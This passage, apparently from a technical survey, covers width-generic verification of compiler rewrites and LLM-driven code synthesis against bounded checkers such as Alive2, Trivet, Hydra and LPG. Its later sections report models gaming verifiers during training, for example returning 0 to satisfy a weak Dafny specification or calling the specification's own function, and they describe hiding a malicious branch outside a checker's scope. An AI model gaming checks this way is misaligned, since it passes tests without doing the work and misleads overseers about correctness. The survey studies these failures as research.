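In one case, the old code tests the sign bit of a number x and returns either a calculated value or 0. The faulty new code replaces the sign test with a comparison that uses 1 << (C + 1), where C must be one less than the width of x. The model's candidate counterexample had a 2-bit x, a 3-bit result, x = 1 and C = 1. With these values, the old code returns 0, but the new code shifts a 2-bit number by two places, which gives poison in LLVM. A rewrite rule may not replace 0 with poison, so this rule is wrong, as Lean confirmed.

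C + 1 always equals the width of x, so the new code returns poison at every width, and a check at 128 bits would have found this error too.

Trivet proved all 30 valid loop-free rules with variable widths and refuted all 30 invalid ones:

| Rules with variable widths | Successes | Median time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 30 of 30 | 614 seconds | 138 to 1,748 seconds |
| Invalid | 30 of 30 | 56 seconds | 32 to 204 seconds |

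Proving the rules with variable widths took only slightly longer on average (722 seconds) than proving a matching set at fixed widths (647 seconds). Some of the variable-width proofs cover every width that meets a condition, such as being even.

Without the scaffold, the model had to write the complete proofs itself, and it proved 24 of the 30 valid rules and refuted 25 of the 30 invalid ones. For the 24 rules that it proved both with and without the scaffold, the scaffold reduced the average cost from $13.93 to $1.48 and the average time from 54 minutes to 13.

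These perfect scores come from selected rules. Liao and colleagues obtained the valid rules with existing methods for generalizing rewrites, so the set favours rules those methods can handle. They made the invalid rules by replacing the fixed width in a faulty rule with a variable, so most of the errors were probably present at the original width. The experiment provides little evidence about how well a model would detect a rule that is correct at 128 bits but wrong at 256, especially if the error appears on only one input.

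Trivet covers integer instructions, including multiplication, division and counting 1s, but not memory, floating-point numbers or the deprecated value "undef". Loop-free code must form a single block, so it has to choose between values with an if-then-else instruction instead of a jump. Trivet has limited support for one simple form of loop.

### Coverage and trust

The methods differ in the claims they accept, the widths they cover and the software a user has to trust.

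| Method | Operations | Widths in one claim | Widths covered | What must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niemetz and colleagues | arithmetic, bitwise operations, shifts | one | all | the translation, the axioms and an SMT solver |
| Berger and colleagues | the same, plus joining, extracting and extending | several | all | the translation, its simplification rules and an SMT solver |
| ParaBit | those covered by its 99 axioms | several | all | the axioms and the program that applies them |
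| Mask encoding | integer operations without overflow marks | several | up to 64 bits | the encoding and Bitwuzla |
| Trivet | LLVM integer instructions, including poison | several | all that meet the stated conditions | Lean's kernel, the Lean model of LLVM and the program that writes the theorem |

For the integer translations, the solver's answer is the weakest point, because an LRAT certificate covers only reasoning about single bits, and these proofs also use integer arithmetic and general axioms. Agreement between solvers gives some protection. In the 2019 study, all three solvers proved 64% of the translated problems about equivalent expressions, but only 24% of those about invertibility conditions. Many of the other results rested on one or two solvers. Niemetz and colleagues said their long-term goal was to produce proofs that a proof assistant can check.

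Trivet already produces such proofs, and a mistake by the language model cannot make Lean accept a false theorem unless Lean has a bug. But the theorem could misdescribe the code. Liao and colleagues had to add immediate undefined behaviour and several operations to the existing Lean model of LLVM, and an error in these additions would affect every proof that uses them.

### From every width to integers of any size

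A proof for all widths can also cover Python's unbounded integers, whereas a 128-bit proof covers them only if a theorem shows that 128 bits are enough. Suppose a loop-free program uses addition, subtraction, multiplication, comparisons and bitwise operations, and neither the program nor its specification refers to the width. For any given inputs, the program computes a fixed number of values, so some width is large enough to hold all of them and the values in the specification. At that width nothing wraps around, so the fixed-width program returns the same answer as the Python program. The proof covers that width, so the answer is correct.

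The same argument works for a proof that covers only even widths, because there is always a larger even width. It doesn't work for the mask encoding, which stops at 64 bits. If the program can produce negative numbers, the proof must use a signed interpretation of its values. Division needs care because SMT-LIB defines a result for division by zero and Python does not.

The proof of program B, the correct midpoint program, therefore applies to non-negative Python integers without further work. A proof for Python integers does not always carry over to fixed widths, as program A shows. Program A overflows for some pair of inputs at every fixed width, although a large enough width avoids overflow for any particular pair.

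## How AI systems write code against a bounded checker

Most tools that automatically write loop-free code rely on a checker that covers only certain widths. A generator proposes a program, and a solver either proves it correct at those widths or returns a counterexample, which the generator uses to try again. The generator was another solver query in the earliest of these tools and is a language model in several recent ones.

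### Counterexample-guided synthesis

The general name for this loop is counterexample-guided synthesis. Gulwani and colleagues built it into Brahma, their 2011 tool for writing short bit-manipulating programs. Solvers have trouble with the full problem, "find a program that is correct for every input", so the loop alternates between two easier queries:

1. Find a program that gives the right result on all the test inputs collected so far.
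2. Find an input on which this program gives a wrong result.

If the solver finds such an input, the loop adds it to the tests and starts again. If no such input exists, the program is correct at that width. If no program of the allowed form passes the tests, then none meets the specification. The loop must end because a fixed width allows only finitely many inputs and each round adds a new one.

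Suppose the task is the midpoint of two unsigned 8-bit numbers, rounded down, and the only test at the start is the pair 4 and 2. The loop might run like this:

| Proposed program | Result of the solver's check |
|---|---|
| (a + b) >> 1 | wrong for 200 and 100: gives 22, not 150 |
| (a OR b) − ((a XOR b) >> 1) | wrong for 1 and 0: gives 1, not 0 |
| (a AND b) + ((a XOR b) >> 1) | no counterexample |

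Each program passes all the tests that exist when the generator produces it. Gulwani and colleagues give the middle program as a way to average two numbers without overflow. It never overflows, but it rounds halves up, so it fails this specification whenever a + b is odd.

Brahma describes all the programs it might propose with a single formula. The user lists the available instructions, and a program can use each one once. For each instruction, the formula has one variable for its line and one for the source of each input. With only "subtract 1" and AND, there are six possible programs, and two of them clear the lowest 1 in x: x AND (x − 1) and the same with the inputs swapped. Brahma took between one second and 46 minutes to solve each of its 25 problems.

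The search usually needs only a few counterexamples to find a correct program. Kroening and Lewis observed in *Second-Order SAT Solving using Program Synthesis* (2014) that most incorrect candidates are wrong on most inputs. A later version of their tool averaged 2.7 rounds on similar problems. But passing a fixed set of tests is weak evidence that a program is correct when a search can try millions of programs. Kroening and Lewis also ran AHA, a tool that enumerates short programs and tests them on selected inputs. For one problem, it produced 2,284,262 candidates in 12 seconds, far too many to check.

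In the loop, the result's correctness depends only on the last check, so the generator can guess, and its earlier failures don't matter. A language model can therefore serve as the generator. For the same reason, the guarantee covers only the widths in that last check.

### Searching at a small width

Solver queries grow with the width, so searching for a program is faster at a small width. Kroening and Lewis's tool, Kalashnikov, uses this approach to write programs for 32-bit values. Their example is x AND −x, which keeps only the lowest set bit of x. It works at 8 bits for the same reason as at 32, so a faster 8-bit search can find it.

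Constants make this harder, because an 8-bit program contains 8-bit constants. David, Kroening and Lewis (2015), in *Using Program Synthesis for Program Analysis*, list six rules for widening them. The examples here go from 8 bits to 32:

| Rule | 8-bit constant | 32-bit constant |
|---|---|---|
| The width | 8 | 32 |
| One less than the width | 7 | 31 |
| One more than the width | 9 | 33 |
| The same number | 5 | 5 |
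| The same bits at the top, with zeros below | 0x80 | 0x80000000 |
| The same bits, repeated | 0x55 | 0x55555555 |

A constant can fit several rules. In 8-bit code, a 7 may stand for the width minus one, as in x >> 7 for the top bit, or it may stay 7 at every width. Kalashnikov tries the rules in turn and checks each resulting program at full width.

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Find a program that passes the tests and check it at 32 bits.
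2. If it fails, check whether it is correct for every input at the small width.
3. If it is, widen the constants and check the result at 32 bits.
4. If that fails too, increase the small width and continue the search.

The six rules do not work for some programs. For example, the loop-free bit count from earlier ends with a shift by w − 8, which is 8 at 16 bits and 24 at 32 bits. None of the rules turns 8 into 24 here, so they would not produce a correct 32-bit version from a correct 16-bit one.

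Kalashnikov uses the idea behind the small-scope hypothesis only to decide where to search. If a small-width program doesn't work at 32 bits, the search takes longer, but the user never receives a program that fails at that width.

David and colleagues ran it on 29 bit-manipulation and similar problems, with a three-minute limit for each. It solved 22, and the solutions averaged about four instructions. They call the small-width strategy "often successful" but don't report how often a program carried over to larger widths. Across all their experiments, including proofs about loops, finding candidates took 86% of the time and checking them took 14%. A better generator could therefore save more time than a faster checker.

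### Hydra and general rewrites

Compiler developers usually want a rule that covers many programs, so they have to generalize each rewrite they find. LLVM's contributor guide shows how this can go wrong. For signed numbers, a compiler can replace the test x / 123 < x with x > 0. If the rule allows any constant C in place of 123, it fails for C = 1, because x / 1 is never smaller than x, so the general rule must exclude C = 1.

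Hydra, the 2024 tool by Mukherjee and Regehr, automates this work without a language model. It starts from a rewrite such as replacing (y − 42) · 2048 with (y − 42) << 11 for 64-bit values, and goes through these steps:

1. Remove irrelevant parts. The subtraction plays no role, so the rule becomes z · 2048 = z << 11.
2. Shrink the rule to 4 bits and find new constants, such as z · 2 = z << 1.
3. Replace the constants with symbols and search for a formula that relates them. This gives z · C = z << log₂(C), on condition that C is a power of two.
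4. Check the rule at every possible width up to 64 bits.

The last step matters because a formula can be correct at a narrow width by accident. At 3 bits, the only powers of two are 1, 2 and 4, and multiplying by them shifts a number left by 0, 1 and 2 places. The formula C >> 1 gives these shifts, so z · C = z << (C >> 1) is a correct 3-bit rule when C is a power of two. At 4 bits the rule fails for C = 8, because it shifts by four places instead of three.

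Hydra also makes such accidents less likely by restricting its formulas, which may contain the width of a variable but no fixed numbers except 0, 1 and −1. For example, two left shifts by C₁ and C₂ places can become one shift by C₁ + C₂. At 32 bits, this rule is correct under the condition C₁ + C₂ < 32. At 16 bits, the same condition allows two shifts by 10 places to become one shift by 20, which returns poison in LLVM. Hydra instead looks for the condition C₁ + C₂ < w, where w is the variable's width, which works at both widths.

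If the 4-bit version doesn't lead to a general rule, Hydra starts again at the original width. Like Kalashnikov, it therefore doesn't depend on narrow results holding for wider values, at least up to 64 bits. It does depend on this above 64 bits. When a rule passes at every width up to that limit, Hydra generates compiler code with no width check, so the compiler may apply the rule to 128-bit or 256-bit integers without a proof for them.

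Mukherjee and Regehr started with 26,162 rewrites that another tool had found in a standard set of benchmark programs. Hydra generalized some aspect of 77% of them in about seven hours, with processor time limited to ten minutes per rewrite. They built a set of 196 rules from the results, which LLVM applied 450,493 times while compiling the same programs. The compiled programs all gave the expected output. This is a useful test of Hydra's own code, but it could easily miss an error that appears only on rare inputs.

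### LPO: a language model proposes the rewrite

Hydra needs a rewrite to start from. *LPO* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026; first described in 2025) uses a language model to find rewrites that LLVM's developers have missed. It takes short instruction sequences from programs that LLVM has already optimized and asks the model for a better version. LLVM's optimizer checks the syntax of the answer and simplifies it further if possible. LPO then discards answers that don't look like an improvement and passes the rest to Alive2. It returns any syntax error or counterexample to the model, which may try once more.

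In one case, the old code limits a signed 32-bit number x to the range 0 to 255 and stores the result in 8 bits. It returns 0 if x is negative, and otherwise the smaller of x and 255. The model proposed taking the larger of x and 0, then the smaller of that and 255, which saves an instruction. Its first answer used instructions that don't exist in LLVM, but the second was valid and Alive2 proved it correct.

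The proof covers 32-bit inputs and 8-bit results because those are the types in the extracted code. This rewrite would also work with wider inputs, since both versions give 0 for a negative x and the smaller of x and 255 for any other x. LPO doesn't check this. It saves the pair of instruction sequences for people to study and generalize.

LPO records a rewrite only if Alive2 proves it correct, so it may miss a good one when the solver times out.

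Xu and colleagues tested six models on 25 missed rewrites that LLVM users had reported after the models' training data ended. They ran each model five times, with and without feedback. The table shows the average number of rewrites found per run for three of the models.

| Model | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 | 7.4 |
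| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 10.4 | 15.6 |

Feedback helped every model, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of counterexamples, because the runs with feedback also allowed a second attempt and some of the feedback was about syntax. Over eleven months of development and occasional testing, LPO found 62 rewrites missing from LLVM. LLVM's developers confirmed 28 of these and added another 13 to the compiler.

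### LPG: a language model generalizes the rewrite

LPG does the same job as Hydra, but a language model proposes the general rule. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain LPG with a rewrite from LLVM's issue tracker. A maintainer had written about that rewrite, "I don't know how to generalize this specific fold."

In that rewrite, V is a 64-bit value of at most 63. The old code negates V, shifts the result right by 8 bits, and ORs the shifted and unshifted results. The new code returns 0 if V is 0 and otherwise returns a value with every bit set to 1.

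To see why they agree, suppose V is not 0. Since V fits in six bits, −V has 1s in every position above the lowest six. The shift moves enough of these 1s down to fill the lowest six positions, so the OR gives all 1s. The same argument works at any width w for a value of k bits and a shift of C places, as long as C is at least k and at most w − k. If C is smaller, these 1s don't reach the lowest position, and if it is larger, too few remain to fill the lowest k positions.

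LPG reaches this general rule in four stages:

1. It replaces the constants 63 and 8 with symbols and adds conditions, including that C is at most 32.
2. It replaces the instructions that compute V with any value in the same range.
3. It loosens the conditions, for example by changing the limit on C from 32 to 64 − k, and removes unnecessary overflow marks.
4. It replaces the width 64 with w.

Alive2 has to verify the rule after each change, and a second tool estimates whether the new code is still more efficient. During the first stage, the model receives error messages and counterexamples so it can correct its proposals.

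In the fourth stage, LPG uses Alive2 to check the rule at every width up to 64. This doesn't produce a width-generic proof of the kind that Trivet asks a model to write. LPG does this only for rules with no conversions between widths and no fixed numbers except 0, 1 and −1. If a rule passes at some widths but not others, the model suggests a condition such as w ≤ 8, and LPG accepts it only if the rule passes at every width the condition allows. For floating-point rules, LPG checks three standard formats instead.

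With Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the model, LPG generalized 90 of 102 rewrites:

| Type of rewrite | Generalized by LPG | Generalized by Hydra |
|---|---|---|
| Integer | 74 of 81 | 35 of 81 |
| Floating-point | 12 of 16 | not supported |
| Memory | 4 of 5 | not supported |

The 81 integer rewrites include the 40 from Hydra's evaluation. Mukherjee and Regehr reported a success rate of 75%, but when Liao and colleagues ran Hydra's public version, it generalized 23 of the 40 (58%). LPG generalized 36 of the 40. When both tools succeeded, LPG's rule was strictly more general in 22 cases and Hydra's in two.

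Part of the difference comes from how Hydra interprets constants. It may treat a constant as the width of some variable when the two are equal only by coincidence, which makes the resulting rule correct but too narrow. A model that identifies the code's purpose can avoid such mistakes, and Alive2 still checks the result if the model is wrong.

The choice of model made a large difference. With the same checks, the most capable of four Qwen3 models generalized 53 of the 62 rewrites that came from issues reported after May 2025, while the least capable generalized 28.

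### Why halving the width relies on the small-scope hypothesis

When Alive2 times out on a rule in LPG's first stage, LPG halves all the integer widths and tries again, so a rule for 32-bit and 64-bit values becomes one for 16-bit and 32-bit values. It repeats this until Alive2 returns an answer or the widths can't shrink further, for instance because a constant no longer fits. If the narrower rule passes, LPG treats the original as valid. If it fails, or if Alive2 still times out at the narrowest width, LPG drops the rule.

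No general cutoff theorem covers these rules, which can include multiplication and variable shifts. Accepting a 64-bit rule after a 16-bit proof therefore assumes that a rule that is wrong at 64 bits would also be wrong at 16, which is the small-scope hypothesis applied to width. The retry relies on this assumption, although Liao and colleagues write in their description of the fourth stage that correctness at one width does not imply correctness at all widths.

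Kalashnikov and Hydra also work at narrow widths, but they check each result at the original width before accepting it. LPG can't do so here because the check at that width timed out.

The inference can fail in both directions, and LPG's own example shows how it can reject a correct rule. After the first stage, the rule for V allows values of up to 31 bits and shifts of up to 32 places. This is correct at 64 bits, where a 31-bit value allows shifts of up to 64 − 31 = 33 places. If all widths are halved, V has up to 15 bits and the code computes with 32-bit numbers, so the largest safe shift is 32 − 15 = 17 places. But the rule still allows shifts of up to 32 places. With V = 16,384 and a shift of 20, the old code gives 0xFFFFCFFF instead of all 1s. If Alive2 had timed out at 64 bits, the retry would have rejected the rule because its conditions contain the fixed number 32.

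A wrong rule can also pass. Suppose someone proposes to replace the loop-free bit count with a single instruction that counts 1s, and writes the constants in terms of the width. The rule is wrong at 256 bits, but if that check times out, LPG next checks it at 128 bits, where it is correct.

Alive2 usually finds counterexamples much faster than proofs, so most wrong rules never reach the retry. A wrong rule reaches it only if Alive2 couldn't find a counterexample in time, which could happen with a rule that is wrong on only one input.

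The fourth stage offers some protection, because a rule has to pass at each width separately. But it excludes rules that convert between widths, and a rule that timed out once at 64 bits will probably time out again. This stage broadened 78 of the 90 successful rules, and the other 12 kept their original widths or formats. Liao and colleagues don't report how many of the 90 needed the retry, so its effect on the results is unclear.

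In its guide, LLVM advises human contributors to reduce the width after a timeout, and LPG's retry automates this step. If that doesn't help, contributors can tell Alive2 to ignore undefined inputs, although this can hide errors, or run it with a longer time limit. If nothing works, LLVM asks them to submit the proof anyway. A reviewer can then see that the proof is incomplete or covers only 8 bits, and decide whether the rule is likely to hold at other widths. In LPG, no person makes that decision before the tool accepts the rule.

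### 309 rewrites from Claude

In a talk at the EuroLLVM conference in April 2026, Bhat and colleagues described an experiment in which they gave the checker directly to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6. They started with 1,553 fixed-width rewrites from LLVM. The agent picked out the ones that looked clean, then tried to generalize them. It could call the checker at any point, and the mask encoding let each call cover all widths up to 64.

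The task often involves deciding what a constant means. One example in the talk is the 5-bit rule that shifting x left by 4 places and then right by 4 places gives x AND 1. With the same constants, the rule is wrong at 8 bits, because the two shifts leave four bits of x instead of one. Changing both shifts to w − 1 places makes the rule correct at every width w. Keeping the shifts at 4 places and changing the 1 to 2^(w−4) − 1 also makes it correct, for widths above 4 bits. The checker can confirm either version, but it can't determine which is more useful to a compiler.

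The agent produced 309 general rules in an hour, using up a week's allowance of a Claude subscription. Bhat and colleagues then rechecked the rules, and all 309 passed.

The agent had already used the same checker to weed out its mistakes, so that perfect score doesn't measure how often the model's ideas were right. The agent also chose which rewrites to attempt, and the experiment stopped when the allowance ran out, so 309 out of 1,553 (20%) doesn't measure how many the agent could generalize.

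All 309 rules have a proof up to 64 bits, but none for 128-bit integers.

### A solver's verdict as a training reward

In the systems so far, counterexamples guide the search for one program and leave the model itself unchanged. Fang, Kang and colleagues, in *LLM-VeriOpt* (2026), used Alive2 to train the model. They started with a small version of Qwen that has 3 billion parameters and rarely produced correct optimized code. During training, the model proposes several new versions of each function, and the training method makes the versions with higher rewards more likely in future. The basic reward is

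r = t · (1 + a · (1 + m)) + b

Here t is 1 if the answer has the right format, a is 1 if Alive2 establishes that the new code is correct, and m is 1 if the code is identical to the output of LLVM's own optimizer. Each is 0 otherwise. The last term, b, measures how similar the text is to LLVM's output, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong format | 0 to 1 |
| Right format, but no proof | 1 to 2 |
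| Proof, but different from LLVM's output | 2 to 3 |
| Proof, and identical to LLVM's output | 4 |

The similarity term gives the model some guidance even when all its answers are wrong, as most are at first. A proved answer never gets a lower reward than an unproved one. But a correct answer that Alive2 can't prove gets no reward for being correct, so training favours code that is easy for Alive2 to verify as well as correct.

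Fang and colleagues also collected the model's failed attempts together with Alive2's error messages. They trained the model to write an attempt, predict Alive2's response and then correct the attempt if necessary. With further training, the model increasingly gave the right answer on its first attempt. In a final stage, they rewarded faster code and no longer required it to resemble LLVM's output.

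On programs from the test suites of the LLVM and GCC compilers, the share of functions for which the model produced new code with a proof rose from less than 20% to 90%. The resulting programs ran 2.3 times as fast as unoptimized ones, compared with 2.39 times for LLVM's hand-written rewrites. The model's code was better than LLVM's in 20% of cases.

Alive2 also checks the trained model's output before anyone uses it, comparing the whole new function with the old one at the widths the function uses. If Alive2 finds a difference or times out, the system keeps the original code. For a loop-free function, the result doesn't need to carry over to other widths, because the program that runs is the one that Alive2 checked.

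### The systems side by side

| System | Generator | What the checker proves | Widths in the proof | After a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brahma (2011) | SMT solver | a program meets its specification | the target width, 32 bits | no program |
| Kalashnikov (2014) | enumeration, solver and random variation | a program meets its specification | the target width, 32 bits | no program |
| Hydra (2024) | search over formulas | a general rewrite is correct | all up to 64 bits, or a stated subset | no general rule |
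| LPO (2025) | language model | one specific rewrite is correct | those in the extracted code | the rewrite is not recorded |
| LPG (2026) | language model | a general rewrite is correct | all up to 64 bits or a stated subset; otherwise the original widths, or narrower ones after a retry | halves all widths and tries again |
| EuroLLVM pipeline (2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 | a general rewrite without overflow marks is correct | all up to 64 bits | the rewrite does not count as verified |
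| LLM-VeriOpt (2026) | Qwen model trained with Alive2 | one new function refines the old one | those in the function | keeps the original code |

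## Whether the small-scope hypothesis holds for AI-written code

LPG retries at half the width, and Hydra uses 64-bit results for wider integers. Both methods depend on a passed check being good evidence about inputs it didn't cover. Jackson's hypothesis gives a reason to accept that evidence, but he based it on designs and programs that people wrote. An AI system may make different mistakes, and it may have revised its code until the checker accepted it.

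### From a passed check to a likely conclusion

Suppose a model writes many programs for a task, and a solver checks each one within some scope, such as a width of 128 bits. An error is visible if it affects some input within the scope, and hidden if it affects only inputs outside it. The solver rejects every program with a visible error and accepts the rest. If C programs are correct on all inputs and H have only hidden errors, the share of accepted programs that have an error is H / (C + H).

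The share of accepted programs that are wrong can vary widely. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 50 of 1,000 candidates are wrong. If one of the 50 has a hidden error and passes the check, about 0.1% of the accepted programs are wrong. If the model has optimised its code against the checker and 20 pass, the share is about 2%. It is far higher when the model rarely succeeds. If 950 candidates are wrong and the check misses only 2% of them, it accepts 19 wrong programs alongside 50 correct ones, a share of about 28%.

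| Illustrative case | Correct | Visible errors | Hidden errors | Wrong share of accepted programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually right | 950 | 49 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Usually right, optimised against the checker | 950 | 30 | 20 | 2.1% |
| Usually wrong | 50 | 931 | 19 | 28% |

In each of the three cases, most errors are visible, so the small-scope hypothesis holds as Jackson stated it. To conclude that an accepted program is probably correct outside the scope, a user also needs to know that correct candidates are much more common than candidates with hidden errors and that the search doesn't favour the latter.

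Correct candidates are often rare. The model that Fang and colleagues trained with Alive2 initially produced new code with a proof for fewer than one function in five. Retrying doesn't change the ratio of C to H if each attempt is independent. But if the model can't write a correct program, the loop can only return a program with a hidden error or return nothing.

The closest we have to a measured value of H / (C + H) comes from Niemetz and colleagues. About 8% of their solver-generated expressions were correct at 4 bits but wrong at some other width. The fraction could be much lower or higher for code written by a language model and checked at 128 bits.

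### Mistakes in model-written code

The experiments with planted errors assume that a faulty program differs only slightly from a correct one, which software testers call the competent programmer hypothesis. This is only roughly true of people. Gopinath, Jensen and Groce found in *Mutations* that a typical human bug fix changes three or four tokens, such as names, numbers and operators, and seldom matches a standard planted error.

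Some of this evidence should carry over to models, because they learn from human code. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models on completing code at places where programmers had previously made mistakes, and found that 44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones. The share is probably lower in ordinary work, because the test used only places with a known human bug. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites one analysis that found common human mistakes in model-written code, but also another that identified ten bug patterns unlike those in human code.

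Many errors in AI-written code involve boundary values. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) lists missing corner cases as the second most common problem, after misunderstanding the task, across three early code models. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) examined 86,726 compilation and runtime errors from seven models and repeatedly found missing boundary checks and faulty arithmetic. It did not cover programs that run normally but return a wrong answer, which are the main concern here.

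A bounded check works well for most corner cases. Zero, equal inputs and the largest value exist at every width, so a check of all 8-bit inputs includes them. Whether it catches overflow depends on how the program sets its widths. If a program adds two w-bit numbers in w bits, as midpoint program A does, the error appears at every width, but if it stores a result in a type whose size stays fixed while the inputs grow, a narrow check can miss the overflow.

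*The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of C++ programs, describes an error that a bounded check missed. The task is to subtract the smallest prime divisor of n from n repeatedly until nothing is left, and to count the subtractions. For an even n the divisor is always 2, so the answer is n / 2. A program written by Google's Gemma 3 model stored n in 64 bits but the count in a 32-bit signed integer, which overflows when n reaches 2^32. The bounded checker ESBMC examined ten iterations of each loop and reported success. The overflow occurred in three of the eight test cases.

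Loop-free code can contain the same mistake. Suppose a program computes n / 2 for even n and stores the result in a 32-bit signed integer. It is correct for every unsigned 32-bit n, so a check of all those inputs would accept it, but it is wrong at n = 2^32.

Mahmud and colleagues compared 7,223 programs from three open-weight models with 1,695 human solutions to the same competition problems. They ran the programs with sanitizers, which report overflows and memory errors as they happen.

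| Result | Model-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Any sanitizer error, share of compiled programs | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| Integer overflow or invalid shift, per 100 compiled programs | 5.05 | 0.66 |
| Any sanitizer error, share of programs that passed all their tests | 1.8% | 3.6% |
| Violation found by ESBMC, share of programs it could decide | 56.9% | 60.1% |

The human programs had an advantage because competition judges had already accepted them, while the model-written programs were unfiltered first answers. After adjusting for how many tests each program passed, Mahmud and colleagues still found that the odds of a sanitizer error were about twice as high in the models' code. Among programs that passed every test, however, the human ones had more errors. This group is closest to code that a checker has accepted, but it contains only 14 faulty model-written programs and 27 faulty human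 ones. The ESBMC comparison also favours the models, though ESBMC could decide only 40% of the programs and allowed inputs that the problems exclude. These results don't settle whether accepted code from a model has more hidden errors than accepted code from a person, and they cover only three models, from 2024 and 2025.

*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) reports a much higher rate. Their company's tool flagged 87% of the programs that seven models wrote for prompts about integer arithmetic. A typical flagged program requests memory for n four-byte integers without checking that 4n fits. If n is 2^30 + 1 and sizes have 32 bits, 4n wraps around to 4, so the program receives four bytes for more than a billion numbers. The tool's formula fixes the width at 32 bits, but memory sizes on a 64-bit system normally have 64 bits, so 4n fits for every non-negative 32-bit n. Some flagged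 programs therefore have an error at 32 bits but not at 64.

Blain and Noiseux also asked the models to review 89 programs that the models had written for security problems. The solver Z3 had confirmed a flaw in each program, and the models identified 70 as vulnerable. In a smaller test, telling models to write secure code lowered the share of flagged programs only from 65% to 61%.

Runtime counts like these miss errors from constants that are correct at only one width. For example, a shift by 127 that extracts the top bit of a 128-bit number passes every test at 128 bits and triggers no sanitizer. To count such errors, researchers would have to run accepted programs at widths not already checked.

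### How selection can favour hidden errors

A checker that only filters finished programs doesn't change how many hidden errors the model makes. It does affect that number if the model revises its code using the verdicts, or if training rewards accepted programs. Visible errors then become rarer, while hidden ones go unpenalized.

Rewarding short or fast code can favour errors that a check at a small width misses. For example, the loop-free method for counting leading zeros needs six copying steps at 64 bits but only five at 32. A search that checks programs at 32 bits and rewards shorter ones will therefore remove the sixth step, and the resulting program will be correct at 32 bits but wrong at 64.

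A wide scope rules out using a lookup table as a shortcut. At 8 bits, a program with one input can store all 256 answers in a table. At 128 bits, the table would need 2^128 entries, so a short program has to use some structure in the problem, though that structure may exist only at that width.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) sets up a simple version of the problem. A model must replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, using a given table. The result has twelve digits, each 1 or 2, so there are 4,096 possible answers. The verifier checks only the last pair, so it accepts 1,024 answers, of which only one is correct. All 1,024 earn the same reward, so the reward does not favor the correct one.

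Larger models exploit such gaps in practice. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studied tasks that require a model to work out a logical rule from examples. When the verifier checked only the output's results on the given cases, training led models to adopt shortcuts that passed without a general rule. Training with a stricter verifier, which also required the output to work on a task with the same logical structure, eliminated the shortcuts. GPT-5 used such shortcuts, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which had not gone through this kind of training, did not. For loop-free code, a comparable precaution is to check at a width that the model never received feedback on. That check stops being independent once its results guide further revisions.

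Formal verifiers are open to the same problem. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier uses an SMT solver to prove that code meets its specification. The average reward on unseen tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581, where 1 means a verified program. Tan then read the model's answers to five of these tasks. In a cowbell-packing task, the specification required only that the result not be negative, and the model's program returned 0. In another task, the specification included a function that computed the answer, and the model's program called it.

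Five tasks are too few to show how much of the improvement came from such tricks. When Tan removed tasks with poor specifications and repeated the training, the best reward was 0.247, but the filter also removed the easiest tasks.

*LLM-Vectorizer* (Taneja, Laird et al., 2024) gives a rough measure of how many wrong programs a weak checker accepts. GPT-4 rewrote loops to process eight numbers at a time and could revise each program up to ten times, using the results of tests on random inputs. Of 149 programs, 125 passed. Alive2 then refuted 37 of the 125, verified 57 within its limit on loop iterations, and could not decide the other 31, so at least 29.6% of the accepted programs were wrong. One of them read eight array elements even where the original code would have read none, which is undefined behaviour that the tests did not detect. The study had no comparison group without feedback,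 so it doesn't show whether the revisions made hidden errors more common.

An SMT solver is a much stronger checker than random tests and more reliable than a learned verifier. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that after about 450 rounds of training against a fine-tuned AI verifier, a model's reward rose well above its real accuracy, as judged by GPT-4o. This did not happen when the model was trained against a fixed set of rules. With a sound solver, a model can earn reward for incorrect code only if the specification is weak or the code fails on inputs outside the scope.

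None of these experiments used a checker whose gap was its limited bit width. They make it plausible that training against a 64-bit check would produce more rules that fail at 128 bits, but they don't show how large the effect would be.

### When an attacker chooses the input

The small-scope hypothesis is about the number of errors, but in ordinary use the harm from an error also depends on how often the program runs on a failing input. The bit count that fails only when all 256 bits are 1 would practically never fail on random data. But an attacker who can choose the input needs only one attempt, and can find the failing input by giving the code to a solver at 256 bits. The Cranelift flaw was likewise exploitable because a hostile program could supply the addresses that the compiler mishandled.

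Model-written systems code often relies on its callers to supply safe inputs. In *Agentic Model Checking*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a helper function, adapted from the AI-generated operating system VibeOS, that reads four bytes from memory without checking that four are available. In the example program they built around it, every caller checks the length first, so the helper works correctly. But the function is public, so other code can call it with a shorter buffer. A proof that assumes the buffer holds at least four bytes is valid, but it does not cover such a call.

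A malicious author can also hide a fault outside the scope. Suppose a Python program contains the test `x >> 128 == K`, where K is a secret positive number, and returns a harmful result if the test succeeds. For every 128-bit x, the shift gives 0 and the test fails, so an exact check of all 128-bit inputs will prove the program correct. A random 256-bit input has a one in 2^128 chance of triggering the fault, but the author, who knows K, can trigger it at will.

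The same trick works with loops. *Exploring Locally Bounded Translation Validation* (Jelvani, Martin and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example in which an edit makes a loop skip its work from the third iteration onwards. If Alive2 unrolls the loop fewer than three times, it finds no difference between the old and new code.

No check of the program's results within the scope can reveal such a fault, because there the program behaves exactly like a correct one. A solver can still determine whether each branch is reachable at 128 bits, and a reviewer can then ask why the program contains a branch that never runs. This would expose the test with K, but not the fault in the bit count, because the faulty addition runs on every input.

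For security, therefore, exposing most errors within the scope is not enough, because a single hidden error can be as serious as a visible one if the program may receive inputs outside the scope.

### Specifications written by models

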